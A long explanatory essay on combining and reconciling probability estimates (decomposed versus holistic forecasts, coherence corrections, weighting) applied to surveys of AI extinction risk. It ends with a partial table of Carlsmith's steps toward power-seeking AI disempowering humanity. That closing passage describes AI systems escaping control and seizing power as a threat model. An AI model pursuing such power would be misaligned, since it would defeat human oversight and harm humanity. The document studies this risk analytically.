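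ForecastBench scores forecasts of whether several events will all happen, using questions it builds by combining separate questions about each event. But if the events are independent, multiplying their separate probabilities is correct, and the question doesn't test whether a model can revise the probability of one event given that another has happened. An overall score that mixes compound and simple questions also doesn't show whether holistic or decomposed estimates are more accurate.

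#### An unscored example

Astral Codex Ten tried an AI forecaster made by the company FutureSearch. It gave a 7% chance that Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040, citing "a tough conjunctive chain of requirements". More than 200 viruses cause colds, the project trying to stop them has little time, people may not use the treatments, and nobody routinely counts colds.

The last of these affects whether anyone could verify the result, not whether colds become rarer. It belongs in a forecast of how a bet will be settled, but including it would make an estimate of the event itself too low. The explanation also describes the target as an extraordinarily high bar "without transformative AI acceleration", which suggests that such acceleration is another route to the target, one the chain leaves out.

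The forecast gives no probabilities for the steps, so it is a holistic estimate with a chain of reasons attached. Another company's AI gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. The agreement is some reassurance against careless mistakes, but all three may have considered the same obstacles and overlooked the same routes, and nobody can score their forecasts until 2040.

### Long chains, rare events and expert judges

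Some studies of decomposition concern tasks other than judging whether an event will happen. *Divide and Conquer?* (Henrion, Fischer and Mullin, 1993), for example, dealt with probability distributions, in which a person spreads probability over the possible values of a quantity.

The forum post *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition* looked for tests of forecasting yes-or-no events by multiplying the probabilities of their steps. It quotes a 2006 review by Lawrence and colleagues, who found that researchers had rarely compared decomposed forecasts with those of a control group that judged the whole. The clearest successes they cite were in extending series of numbers, such as monthly sales, where people did better by estimating the trend and the seasonal pattern separately. They also warn that splitting a question can reduce accuracy when the parts are less familiar than the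 whole, or when answering many questions tires people.

The scored comparisons of human estimates mostly used students or untrained volunteers, and questions whose answers the researchers could look up. In the quantity experiments, the researchers also chose the parts. When Armstrong and colleagues let 11 students choose their own parts, the students did worse on both questions than 11 others who were given the parts, though the difference was not significant. A forecaster estimating the chance of a new kind of event also has to choose the parts, and so may gain less accuracy than the published results suggest.

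The forum post proposes a direct test in which four forecasters would each spend 20 minutes per question, using either explicit steps or some other method, assigned at random. They could make 70 forecasts in under six hours. This would be a reasonable start for events of middling probability but far too few for rare ones. If 70 events each had a 2% chance, one or two would occur on average, but there is also about a 40% chance of seeing one or two if the true rate is 4%. Telling those two rates apart reliably would take several hundred rare events, each with a chain of steps that a forecaster had judged in advance.

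## Reconciling two estimates that disagree

A forecaster who has a holistic estimate and a product of stage probabilities, and no record showing which is usually closer, still needs one number. Suppose someone gives a bill a 0.6 chance of passing the lower house of a parliament, a 0.5 chance of passing the upper house if it passes the lower one, and a 0.4 chance of passing both. The first two numbers multiply to 0.3, not 0.4, so the three are incoherent, like the meteorologist's rain forecasts.

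The forecaster could keep the parts and accept 0.3, or keep the 0.4 and raise the upper house's figure from 0.5 to 0.67. Considering whether a bill that has just passed the lower house really has a two-in-three chance in the upper house may show that one of the numbers was careless. If all three original numbers still seem reasonable, the forecaster can compromise. The average of 0.3 and 0.4 is 0.35, but the parts would still multiply to 0.3, so the forecaster would have to adjust them as well.

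### Treating the numbers as noisy readings

Lindley and colleagues treat stated probabilities as imperfect measurements. Their internal approach assumes that the person has a coherent set of probabilities in mind and that each stated number is one of these plus a random error. The person then looks for the coherent set closest to the stated numbers, giving more weight to numbers expected to have smaller errors.

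They often measure closeness in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where a probability of 0.5 becomes 0. They think people's errors vary less in size on this scale, because people state probabilities near 0 or 1 more precisely, in absolute terms, than probabilities near one half. In log-odds, the forecaster's 0.4 is −0.41 and the product, 0.3, is −0.85. With equal weights, the average is −0.63, or a probability of 0.35. If the product gets twice the weight, the average is −0.70, or a probability of 0.33.

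Averaging the plain probabilities gives almost the same answers here as averaging the log-odds, but the two methods differ when one estimate is very small. If a holistic estimate is 10% and a product is 0.1%, the plain average is about 5% and the log-odds average is about 1%. The plain average would still be about 5% if the product were one in a million.

Lindley and colleagues also show how to choose the weights. Suppose the errors in the forecaster's three numbers are unrelated and equally large. An error of 0.1 in the 0.6 changes the product by only 0.05, and an error of 0.1 in the 0.5 changes it by 0.06. The variance of the product's error (a measure of its typical size, squared) is therefore 0.5² + 0.6² = 0.61 times that of the holistic estimate. Weights should be inversely proportional to variance, so the product gets 1 / 0.61 = 1.64 times the weight:

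(0.4 + 1.64 × 0.3) / (1 + 1.64) = 0.34

In one example, a person puts the chance of dying from cancer at 0.35, the chance of getting cancer at 0.40 and the chance of dying from it if they get it at 0.70. The last two multiply to 0.28, and the reconciled estimate of the chance of dying from cancer is 0.31.

The choice of scale can change the weights greatly when the steps are unlikely. For two steps with a 0.1 chance each, the same reasoning gives the product 50 times the weight of the holistic estimate if errors are constant in probability, but only 0.6 times if they are constant in log-odds. Lindley and colleagues suggest that log-odds may suit small probabilities better.

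### Passing the correction back to the parts

To adjust all three numbers at once, the forecaster chooses new values a and b for the two parts that minimise

(a − 0.6)² + (b − 0.5)² + (ab − 0.4)²

The answer is a = 0.63 and b = 0.54, with a product of 0.34. Minimising squared differences in log-odds gives the same figures to two decimal places. The table compares the options. In the two rows with fixed weights, the log-odds of both parts increase by the same amount until the product of the parts reaches the new value.

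| Choice | Lower house | Upper house, if it passes the lower | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the parts | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Keep the holistic estimate, change the upper house | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| Equal weights | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| Twice the weight on the product | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| Minimise all the changes together | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.34 |

The statistician Leonard Savage complained in 1954 that probability theory requires people to remove an inconsistency but doesn't specify how, although in practice they give up the opinions they are unsure of and keep the firm ones. Lindley and colleagues make this precise by asking the person for a range around each number, then adjusting the numbers with wide ranges more. If the forecaster is certain of the 0.6 because of the governing party's majority, that figure stays, the upper house's rises to 0.54 and the chance of both becomes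 0.33.

The reconciled estimate should be more precise than the holistic one, but the size of the gain depends on whether the errors are correlated. In the bill example, uncorrelated errors reduce the variance to 38% of the holistic estimate's. If each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because the same optimism about the bill affects all three answers, the variance only falls to 75%. The reconciled value is 0.34 in both cases. Lindley and colleagues found the same in their energy example, where correlation greatly reduced the gain in precision but didn't change the reconciled value.

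Their external approach is for someone who hears another person's numbers and wants to form their own opinion. Suppose a person gives an event a 0.6 chance and its opposite a 0.3 chance. The internal approach reconciles these to 0.65 for the event. A listener who starts at even odds, and knows that this person typically says about 0.73 for events that happen and 0.27 for events that don't, should put the event at about 0.77, because the person is much more likely to state these numbers if the event is going to happen. In an extreme case, if a meteorologist always says 0.6 before a wet day and 0.4 before a dry one, listeners can be certain whether it will rain.

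This requires knowing how the person's past numbers compared with outcomes, and Lindley and colleagues consider such judgments the main practical obstacle to their method. They also raise a philosophical objection, that someone who is incoherent about the weather may be just as incoherent about the size of their own errors. They answer that the process has to assume coherence somewhere, because otherwise each correction would need another correction first.

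### Moving to the nearest coherent set

Osherson and Vardi proposed a version that needs no judgments about anyone's errors and works for many people and events at once. Their coherent approximation principle replaces the stated probabilities with the coherent set with the smallest total squared difference from them. In *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability*, Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues give a fast way to compute this set and prove that the correction never worsens the Brier score, the sum of the squared differences between forecasts and outcomes (1 if the event happens, 0 if not).

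In one of their examples, a judge assigns a probability of 0.95 to one event, 0 to a second event and 0.60 to both together. The second event can't be less likely than both together, so the nearest coherent set of probabilities changes the 0 and the 0.60 to 0.30 each. If the second event doesn't happen, the penalty on these two forecasts falls from 0.36 to 0.18. If both events happen, it falls from 1.16 to 0.98, and if only the second happens, from 1.36 to 0.58.

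The Brier score always improves because it measures squared distance from the outcome that occurs, and moving to the nearest coherent set always reduces that distance. Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs*, describe the coherent sets as a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces and no dents. Each possible outcome is a corner of this solid, because it is a coherent set made up only of zeros and ones. Moving an incoherent set to the nearest point of the solid brings it closer to every point in the solid, including the outcome that occurs.

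The guarantee covers the total score but not each forecast. If both events happen, the correction will have made the judge's forecast for the combination worse by lowering it from 0.60 to 0.30. A forecaster who cares only about the compound event may therefore score worse after the correction.

The proof also assumes that none of the estimates is a conditional probability, so it doesn't cover the bill. A forecaster who gives 0.2 for each of the two parts and 0.04 for the whole is coherent, and so is one who gives 0.8 for each part and 0.64 for the whole. Their averages are 0.5 for each part and 0.34 for the whole, which is incoherent because the parts multiply to 0.25. Adjusting the parts of a chain and the whole together is still reasonable, but it isn't guaranteed to improve the score.

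Predd and colleagues tested the method on five sets of forecasts by groups of 17 to 47 people. Each person judged 34 events, 24 of which combined two simpler ones with "and" or "or". The table gives average Brier scores, where lower is better and always answering 0.5 scores 0.25.

| Subject | Original forecasts | Each person made coherent | Plain average across people | Everyone's forecasts made coherent together |
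|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stocks | 0.309 | 0.273 | 0.286 | 0.245 |
| Economic indicators | 0.243 | 0.220 | 0.207 | 0.200 |
| Basketball, first game | 0.239 | 0.205 | 0.203 | 0.188 |
| Basketball, second game | 0.228 | 0.207 | 0.196 | 0.191 |
| Houston housing and pollution | 0.318 | 0.257 | 0.234 | 0.220 |

Making each person's probabilities coherent lowered the score by 9% to 19%. Before the correction, two of the groups scored worse than someone who always says 0.5. The theorem guarantees that the correction can't raise the score, but only the data show that the gain is large enough to matter. In all five sets, the correction also widened the gap between the average probability people gave to events that happened and the average they gave to events that didn't, which no theorem guarantees.

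### Giving coherent people more weight

The size of the correction differs from person to person, and some researchers use it to decide how much each person's forecast should count. Collins, Mandel and colleagues, in *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, compare several formulas and prefer one in which a person's weight shrinks exponentially:

weight = e^(−βd)

Here d is the distance between the person's numbers and the nearest coherent set, and β controls how quickly a person's weight falls as d grows. Suppose someone gives a 0.7 chance that Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon, 0.4 that Buzz Aldrin was, and 0.8 that it was one of the two. The nearest coherent set is 0.6, 0.3 and 0.9, so d is 0.17. With β at 10, this person gets about 0.18 times the weight of a perfectly coherent one.

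*Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* reports that making each person's forecasts coherent and weighting people by their coherence improved on a plain average of the original forecasts by up to 30%. Collins and colleagues also measured the effect of the weights after everyone's answers had been made coherent. In a reanalysis of general-knowledge answers from 58 students, weighting reduced the average error by up to 21.4%. In a second set of experiments, 2,858 people estimated probabilities about two species of turtle, and the reduction reached 38.0%. But participants could calculate the turtle probabilities exactly from the information they received, so being coherent was almost the same as being right. The 21.4% figure is a better guide to ordinary forecasting, though it too is a best case.

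Weighting helped more when the related statements were far apart in the questionnaire. Students who saw them together could make their numbers consistent without knowing anything about the moon landing. When other questions separated the statements, the students who stayed coherent were more often those who knew the answer. So when a forecaster writes the estimates for the steps and the whole next to each other, agreement between them is weak evidence of knowledge.

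People can also be coherent by accident. A few participants in the turtle experiments answered 0.5 to everything, which is perfectly coherent, and the most severe weighting gave them a lot of influence. Someone who is certain of a wrong answer will also look coherent. Coherence on one question is only a weak guide to accuracy on another. In the general-knowledge test, weights based on a student's other answers improved accuracy only slightly and unevenly. *Improving Accuracy by Coherence Weighting of Direct and Ratio Probability Judgments* likewise found that weights helped less on questions unrelated to the ones used to calculate them, while making people's answers coherent always helped.

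The method works on a large scale. *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* applied it to nearly half a million estimates from about 16,000 people on the 2008 American presidential election. Weighting significantly improved on the coherent approximation principle alone.

### Whether coherent people are more accurate

Several earlier studies found little or no connection between coherence and accuracy. Zhu, Newall and colleagues (2022), in *Clarifying the relationship between coherence and accuracy in probability judgments*, describe one in which more expert doctors gave more accurate estimates but not more coherent ones. In another, 125 economists judged the risks of prostate cancer, and the correlation between coherence and accuracy was −0.06.

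Zhu and colleagues suspected that these studies were too weak to detect a real connection between coherence and accuracy. They asked 268 people, from novices to poker experts, how many of 1,000 three-card deals would be of certain kinds. The kinds came in groups of three, and each deal fell into exactly one kind per group, so a person's answers for a group should have added up to 1,000. The researchers compared coherence on one group with accuracy on another, because careless answers to a single group would have damaged both measures. Most of the correlations were significantly positive, including 25 of 30 for the novices, and none was significantly negative. In a simulation of the economists' study, a real connection of the expected size reached statistical significance only 21% of the time.

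So coherent people tend to be more accurate, but an incoherent set of estimates can still be more accurate than a coherent one. In earlier work on the Bayesian sampler, Zhu and colleagues point out that hedging makes people's estimates less coherent but more accurate. Suppose three outcomes are equally likely, and someone imagines a single case, in which the first outcome occurs. Using the share of imagined cases as the estimates gives 1, 0 and 0, which is coherent but far from the truth. The sampler's formula, with β = 1, gives 2/3, 1/3 and 1/3. These are incoherent because they add up to 4/3, yet their total squared error is 0.11, compared with 0.67 for the coherent estimates. Subtracting 1/9 from each makes them coherent and reduces the error further, to 0.07.

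### When reconciling makes the estimate worse

A compromise between the two estimates helps if they err in opposite directions. In the earlier example of six steps with a true chance of 0.80 each, the product was 0.164, the holistic estimate was 0.310 and the truth was 0.262. An equal-weight average in log-odds gives 0.23, which is closer to the truth than either. But when each step had a true chance of 0.95, the product was 0.405, the holistic estimate was 0.688 and the truth was 0.735. The same average gives 0.55, which is much further from the truth than the holistic estimate alone. Lindley and colleagues' weights would give 0.48, which is worse still, because a product of likely steps has little random error and so gets about three times the weight. Their method assumes that errors are random, but here both estimates are biased low.

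Two estimates can also differ because they are estimates of different events. The town in the earlier example had a 0.30 chance of getting its bridge through the council and a 0.36 chance of getting it by any route. Both numbers are right, and their average isn't the probability of either event. The same problem arises if the steps have a deadline and the holistic estimate doesn't, or if one number covers all deaths from a disease and the other only deaths in hospital. A forecaster should write out how each estimate defines the event before treating a gap as an inconsistency.

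Finally, one number may depend on the other. Suppose the forecaster first gives the bill a probability of 0.4, then sees that the parts multiply to 0.3 and revises the holistic estimate to 0.35. Averaging 0.35 with 0.3 gives 0.325, which counts the product three times as heavily as the original judgment. Someone can also choose the parts so that they multiply to a figure already in mind, in which case the two numbers agree but the second adds no information.

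### Several forecasters

Groups often report the median estimate for each step and multiply the medians, but the product can be far from what any member believes. In this invented example, three forecasters estimate the probabilities of three steps, each conditional on the earlier ones.

| Forecaster | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.144 |
| Ben | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.144 |
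| Chloe | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.144 |
| Median | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.144 |

The medians of the steps multiply to 0.512, although nobody gives the event more than a 15% chance. All three forecasters expect a step to fail, but each expects a different one, so the medians leave out all of their doubts. The product of the medians can also be too low. If the three numbers were 0.9, 0.4 and 0.3, arranged in the same pattern, each person's product would be 0.108 and the product of the medians 0.064. Taking medians before or after multiplying gives the same result when the same forecaster is the median at every step and the others are consistently higher or lower.

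The size of this problem depends on which average is used. With Ana, Ben and Chloe's numbers, combining each step first and then multiplying gives 0.25 for the plain mean and 0.31 for the mean in log-odds. The geometric mean (for three numbers, the cube root of their product) gives 0.144 whether we combine or multiply first. But its probabilities for an event and its opposite may not add up to 1. If two people give an event 0.9 and 0.1, the geometric mean is 0.3 for both the event and its opposite.

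Multiplying before averaging is usually safer, because each forecaster's later probabilities depend on how they imagine the earlier steps succeeding. This advantage disappears when the forecasters know different things. If Ana is the specialist on step 2, Ben on step 3 and Chloe on step 1, the best estimate may be close to 0.2³, or 0.8%, which neither order produces.

Averaging survey answers can also produce incoherent estimates when people skip questions. Predd and colleagues give an example in which one person answers only for p and q, another only for p and "p and q", and a third only for q and "p and q". Each person's answers are coherent, but averaging the available answers gives q a probability of 0.10 and "p and q" a probability of 0.20, which is impossible. The coherent approximation principle can turn such a set of estimates into a coherent one, but it doesn't show whether the gap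 arose because the people who skipped a question had different views from those who answered it.

A group can also use disagreement to decide what to look up. In Alur and colleagues' forecasting system, a model that weighed up several forecasts at first did worse than their plain average. The system improved when they had the model find the points on which the forecasts conflicted and search for facts that would settle them, often a base rate (how frequently similar events have happened) or a claim that one forecast got wrong.

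## One-number estimates of AI catastrophe

Most published figures for the chance that AI destroys humanity come from surveys in which each person gives a single number for the whole event. Nobody can check these numbers against outcomes. But researchers often ask different people nearly the same question in different words, and comparing the results shows how much the answers depend on the wording.

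### Three wordings of one question

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers several times since 2016. In October 2023 it received answers from 2,778 people who had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal, about 15% of those it contacted. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, describe three versions of a question about extinction. A computer assigned one of them to each person at random:

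- The general version asked for the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".
- The control version replaced "future AI advances" with "human inability to control future advanced AI systems".
- The century version was the general one with "within the next 100 years" added.

| Version | People, 2022 | Median, 2022 | Mean, 2022 | People, 2023 | Median, 2023 | Mean, 2023 | Share giving at least 10%, 2023 |
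|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 149 | 5% | 15.7% | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Control | 162 | 10% | 20.5% | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Century | not asked | | | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

In each version the mean is about two to three times the median, because a minority gave very high numbers. In the general version, at least a quarter of respondents in 2023 said 19% or more. Quoting the mean instead of the median can therefore change the survey's reported estimate from 5% to 16%, a larger difference than any change of wording produced.

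Losing control of an AI system is one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction, so the control version describes a narrower event. But its median was twice as high. Grace (2022), in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, called this weird and suggested it might be an accident, because different people had answered the two versions and the median was close to the divide between answers of 5% and 10%.

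The 2023 figures show that she was partly right. People favour round numbers, so a median tends to jump from 5% to 10%. In the general version 47% of people gave at least 10%, just short of the half needed to move the median up, compared with 51% in the control version. If about four more people in every hundred had said 10% to the general version, its median would also have been 10%.

The means don't jump like this, but they differ too. The control version's mean was 3.2 points higher in 2023. If the wording made no difference, a gap that large between groups of this size would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred. The 2022 gap was 4.8 points, but the groups were so small that one that size would arise by chance about one time in twelve. The control wording therefore probably did raise the answers, by about a fifth rather than the factor of two that the medians suggest.

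As with Tversky and Kahneman's earthquake and flood, the added detail may have inflated the estimate or reminded people of a route they had overlooked. The question is also ambiguous, because someone could take the inability to control AI as given and estimate the conditional probability that it would cause extinction, which should be higher.

The gap between the means understates the inconsistency, because AI could also cause a catastrophe while people still controlled it. Grace and colleagues asked some of the same researchers about AI helping dangerous groups make powerful tools such as engineered viruses, and 73% thought this deserved substantial or extreme concern. If such routes could lead to extinction, a group that gives 19.4% for the version about control should give a noticeably higher figure for the general version.

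#### Adding a deadline

The question about the next hundred years should get a lower answer than the general question, and its mean was slightly lower. The ratio of the two means implies that about 89% of the risk falls within the next hundred years.

Similar answers to the two versions are reasonable if people expect very capable AI within a few decades and think its arrival will settle whether humanity survives. People would also give similar answers if they barely noticed the deadline. A third version with a much shorter deadline, such as ten years, would help distinguish these explanations, because people who ignore deadlines would give much the same answer again.

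### The same people, asked about extinction twice

Earlier in the survey, nearly everyone had answered another question that mentioned extinction. They had to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and divide 100% among five outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". In 2023 the mean for "extremely bad" was 9%. The same people later gave extinction or severe disempowerment a mean probability of 14% to 19%, depending on which version of the question they received.

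The median answer was 5% for both the five-way question and the general version. The means are harder to reconcile, because the five-way question should have produced the higher one. Extremely bad outcomes should include extinction, and the five-way question assumed that the powerful machines would exist, which ought to make a catastrophe more likely. Some respondents may have counted severe disempowerment as merely "on balance bad".

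People's tendency to divide probability evenly among the options is another possible explanation, since a lone question suggests two possibilities and the other question listed five. But that question also had five categories in 2022, when its mean for "extremely bad" was 14%, close to the 15.7% for the general version. Between the two surveys the first figure fell by a third while the second hardly moved, so anyone relying on the five-way question alone would report that researchers had become much less worried in a little over a year.

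### All tasks and all occupations

In the AI Impacts surveys, wording had its largest effect on forecast dates. Grace and colleagues asked 1,714 people when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and another 774 when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both questions concerned feasibility, not adoption. The combined forecast reached a 50% chance in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations.

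The second date was 69 years later than the first, and the gap had also exceeded 60 years in 2016 and 2022. The second date should be at most slightly later, because an occupation consists of tasks, and machines that can do every task can do every job, or very nearly.

Grace and colleagues don't know the cause, but they describe two differences in how they asked the questions. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, people had estimated automation dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and had named an existing job they expected to be among the last to be automated.

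"All occupations" is a conjunctive event, so someone who has just named the hardest job to automate has a reason to put the date for all jobs at least as late as the date for that one, whereas someone asked about "every task" can answer from a general impression of AI progress without thinking about any particular task. If this explanation is right, the 2047 date is too early, for the same reason that people overestimate the chance of drawing seven reds in a row. But thinking about one hard job may also have made people overestimate how long it will take to automate, in which case 2116 is too late.

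The form of the answer also affected the estimates. Half the people gave the years by which they expected a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that machines would be able to do every task, and the other half gave the probability of this within 10, 20 and 40 years. The 50% point was 17 years away for the first group and 34 years away for the second.

If the danger came mainly from machines that can do everything, and such machines had only an even chance of being possible by 2116, nearly half of the danger would come more than a hundred years from now. The answers to the century version of the extinction question imply that only about a tenth of it would. They fit the 2047 date much better, although AI could also cause a catastrophe before it can do every job.

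### A tournament of experts and superforecasters

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which 89 superforecasters and 80 experts estimated the chances of various disasters, wrote out their reasons and tried to persuade one another. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 and the median superforecaster 1%. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were 3% among the AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters.

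These questions covered only extinction before a fixed date, while the AI Impacts survey also counted severe disempowerment. The 3% and the 5% are therefore estimates of different events, and the tournament's experts may have been no less worried than the survey's researchers.

Individual estimates also varied enormously around the median. Among superforecasters who gave nonzero estimates for AI, the highest was about 100 billion times the lowest. Most of the AI experts gave estimates between one in a thousand and near certainty.

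#### Do the causes add up?

In the tournament, the estimates for separate causes added up to less than the estimate for extinction as a whole, the opposite of what subadditivity would lead us to expect. The superforecasters' medians were 0.38% for AI, 0.074% for nuclear war and 0.01% for engineered pathogens, a total of about 0.46%, less than half of their 1% for all causes. Natural causes such as asteroids and volcanoes would have to contribute more than AI to close the gap, which would be surprising, since humanity has survived them for hundreds of thousands of years. The experts gave 3% for AI and 0.55% for nuclear war, which leaves 2.45 percentage points of their 6% for all other causes.

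This doesn't show that anyone was incoherent, because adding medians can mislead just as multiplying them can. For example, three forecasters could each put extinction at 1%, with each giving 0.8% to a different one of three causes and 0.1% to each of the other two. The median for every cause would be 0.1%, so the medians would add up to 0.3%, although each forecaster's own estimates add up to 1%.

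The tournament's results were less extreme than this. The institute found that people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for pathogens and nuclear war. The more similar the ranking of forecasters from lowest to highest estimate is across causes, the closer the medians for the causes come to adding up to the median total. Some of the missing probability may belong to dangers that nobody listed, or some forecasters may have written 1% for the total as a convenient small number. To find out, someone would have to compare each forecaster's total with the sum of their own estimates for the causes.

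The danger from AI has little to do with the danger from nuclear weapons, so if the same people give high estimates for both, something about those people is affecting all their answers. It might be a belief about how easily civilisation could collapse, or just a habit of using larger numbers.

#### Who took part

The tournament can't show that expertise raises estimates or that forecasting skill lowers them, because the experts and superforecasters differed in other ways. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement that takes extinction risks especially seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out before the end, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Participants who were best at predicting other people's answers gave lower estimates for every risk, but that skill hasn't been shown to predict accuracy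 about the year 2100.

### Percentages and odds

The Forecasting Research Institute also surveyed 912 college graduates. Their median estimates, given as percentages, were 5% for extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up, people from the same sample first saw ten known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). They then filled in the X in "1 in X". The medians fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

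| Group | Extinction by 2100 | Extinction caused by AI | AI as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 6% | 3% | 50% |
| Superforecasters | 1% | 0.38% | 38% |
| College graduates, in percentages | 5% | 2% | 40% |
| College graduates, as "1 in X" | 1 in 15 million | 1 in 30 million | 50% |

The graduates' estimate for AI fell by a factor of 600,000, but AI's share of the total risk hardly changed. It is between 38% and 50% in all four rows. These are ratios of medians, so they are only a rough guide to what individuals think. People seem to have a fairly stable view of how AI compares with other threats while giving very unstable probabilities for each one.

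The follow-up changed both the format of the answer and the examples people saw beforehand, so we can't tell from it how much of the fall came from the "1 in X" format and how much from the small numbers in the examples. Readers of the institute's announcement suggested testing the two changes separately, for instance by giving the lightning and president examples as percentages, or by asking for odds after examples that are all fairly likely.

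The figure of 1 in 15 million is too low to be a good estimate of extinction from all causes, so it doesn't show that 5% was inflated. At that rate, humanity could expect to last for more than a billion years, yet the asteroid that ended the age of the dinosaurs struck only 66 million years ago. The percentage answers can't be ruled out in the same way, because the weapons and technologies that people worry about are too new to have a long record.

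#### Could the researchers' 5% be an artefact too?

AI Impacts' *FAQ* addresses the worry that researchers who said 5% meant something far smaller. It argues that someone who had 0.0001% in mind and wanted a whole number would write 0% or 1%, and that it would be odd if the many answers of 10% or 50% were also meant to be tiny. Researchers who had thought a lot about the subject, and so had probably come across other examples of rare events, gave similar or somewhat higher numbers. In 2023 their median across the extinction questions was 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought about it little.

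These are good arguments against the idea that people had a tiny probability in mind and wrote it down wrongly, but they are weaker against the possibility that many people had no probability in mind and chose one from the range the question suggested. Such a person could sincerely answer 5% to one question and 1 in 10,000 to another. Comparing people by how much they have thought about the subject doesn't settle this, because people who are already worried are more likely to think about it. Testing the "1 in X" format on AI researchers would check this more directly than any of these arguments.

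AI Impacts has evidence against the suspicion that mostly worried people answered its 2023 survey. The invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, 95% of those who started the survey finished it, and the median estimate of catastrophe was still 5% among respondents who had hardly thought about the subject.

### An audience that came to hear about extinction

In March 2026, Nate Soares gave a talk at Harvard on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he co-wrote. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience of about 180, which used AI Impacts' general wording to ask for the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the talk, the median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. The AI researchers' median in 2023 was 5%.

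Kestin and Soares don't treat this as a measure of general opinion. The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and AI had advanced a great deal since the 2023 survey. Kestin and Soares note that AI systems had by then become able to win the International Mathematical Olympiad, more than a decade earlier than forecasters had predicted in 2021. A rise in better-informed people's estimates over those years would not be surprising either.

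The question had also changed. Kestin and Soares told people to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention", which makes the answer a conditional probability. Suppose someone gives catastrophe a 70% chance if nobody intervenes and 10% if governments do, and thinks intervention is as likely as not. Their overall estimate is 40%, but they should answer 70% to this question. Quoting the Harvard figure as the audience's overall probability of catastrophe leaves out the condition.

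The format also changed. AI Impacts let people type any number, but the Harvard audience chose among seven ranges: under 5%, 5–20%, 20–40%, 40–60%, 60–80%, 80–95% and above 95%. Kestin and Soares calculated means from the midpoint of each range, and before the talk the mean was 50.5%. Picking ranges at random would give a mean of 50% and put 57% of answers at 40% or above, the same share as in the audience.

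After the talk, 61% of the audience chose the same range as before, compared with about one in seven if they had picked at random, so their answers weren't just chance. But the audience's median was close to the middle of the list, where a person with no firm opinion might also be drawn. The same people might well have given a lower figure if most of the ranges had been below 5%.

Everyone chose from the same list both times, so the list can't explain why 29 people moved up during the evening and only six moved down. Those who had heard a little about the subject beforehand moved up by 12 points on average, while among ten self-described experts nobody moved up and two moved down. About an hour of talk and discussion may have given newcomers good reasons to worry, or they may have felt some pressure to agree.

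### How much of the error these comparisons can measure

If two estimates of the same event's probability differ by a factor of k, at least one of them is off by a factor of √k or more. At least one of the college graduates' two estimates of the probability of extinction from AI is therefore off by a factor of about 770 or more.

The researchers' mean answers to the three differently worded extinction questions ranged only from 14% to 19%. The wording therefore seems to have had little effect, but all three questions asked for a percentage from people who had just answered similar questions, so any error caused by that format would affect all three.

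Correcting for the pull towards one half with Costello and Watts's formula would lower an average answer of 16.2% to 12% if d is 0.05 and to 8% if d is 0.1. But the corrected figure would only estimate what people believe without the noise, and that belief could still be far too high or far too low.

It is just as uncertain whether people overlook routes to a catastrophe, which would make their estimates too low. The higher answers to the control version are a hint that some do. But the respondents didn't say which routes they had considered, so we can't tell from the surveys how many they missed.

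In the tournament, the participants most and least worried about AI disagreed sharply about the probability of extinction by 2100 but largely agreed in their forecasts of 45 shorter-run indicators. Most of those indicators will therefore provide little evidence about which side was right, so events may not settle the disagreement soon.

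## Multiplied against overall estimates of AI catastrophe

People who answer a survey with one number for AI catastrophe rarely explain how they reached it. Some people have published a probability for each step towards a catastrophe as well as an overall figure. The best-known sequence of steps is by Joseph Carlsmith, who wrote it as an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. More than thirty other people have since estimated probabilities for his steps, so we can measure how far the product of each person's step probabilities differs from their overall estimate.

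### Six steps to a catastrophe by 2070

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) considers one kind of catastrophe, in which AI systems that people have lost control of take power from humanity. The systems it considers are APS systems, short for advanced, planning and strategically aware. They beat the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and they understand how gaining power over people would affect those plans. Each probability in Carlsmith's chain is conditional on all the earlier steps having happened.

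| Step, by 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
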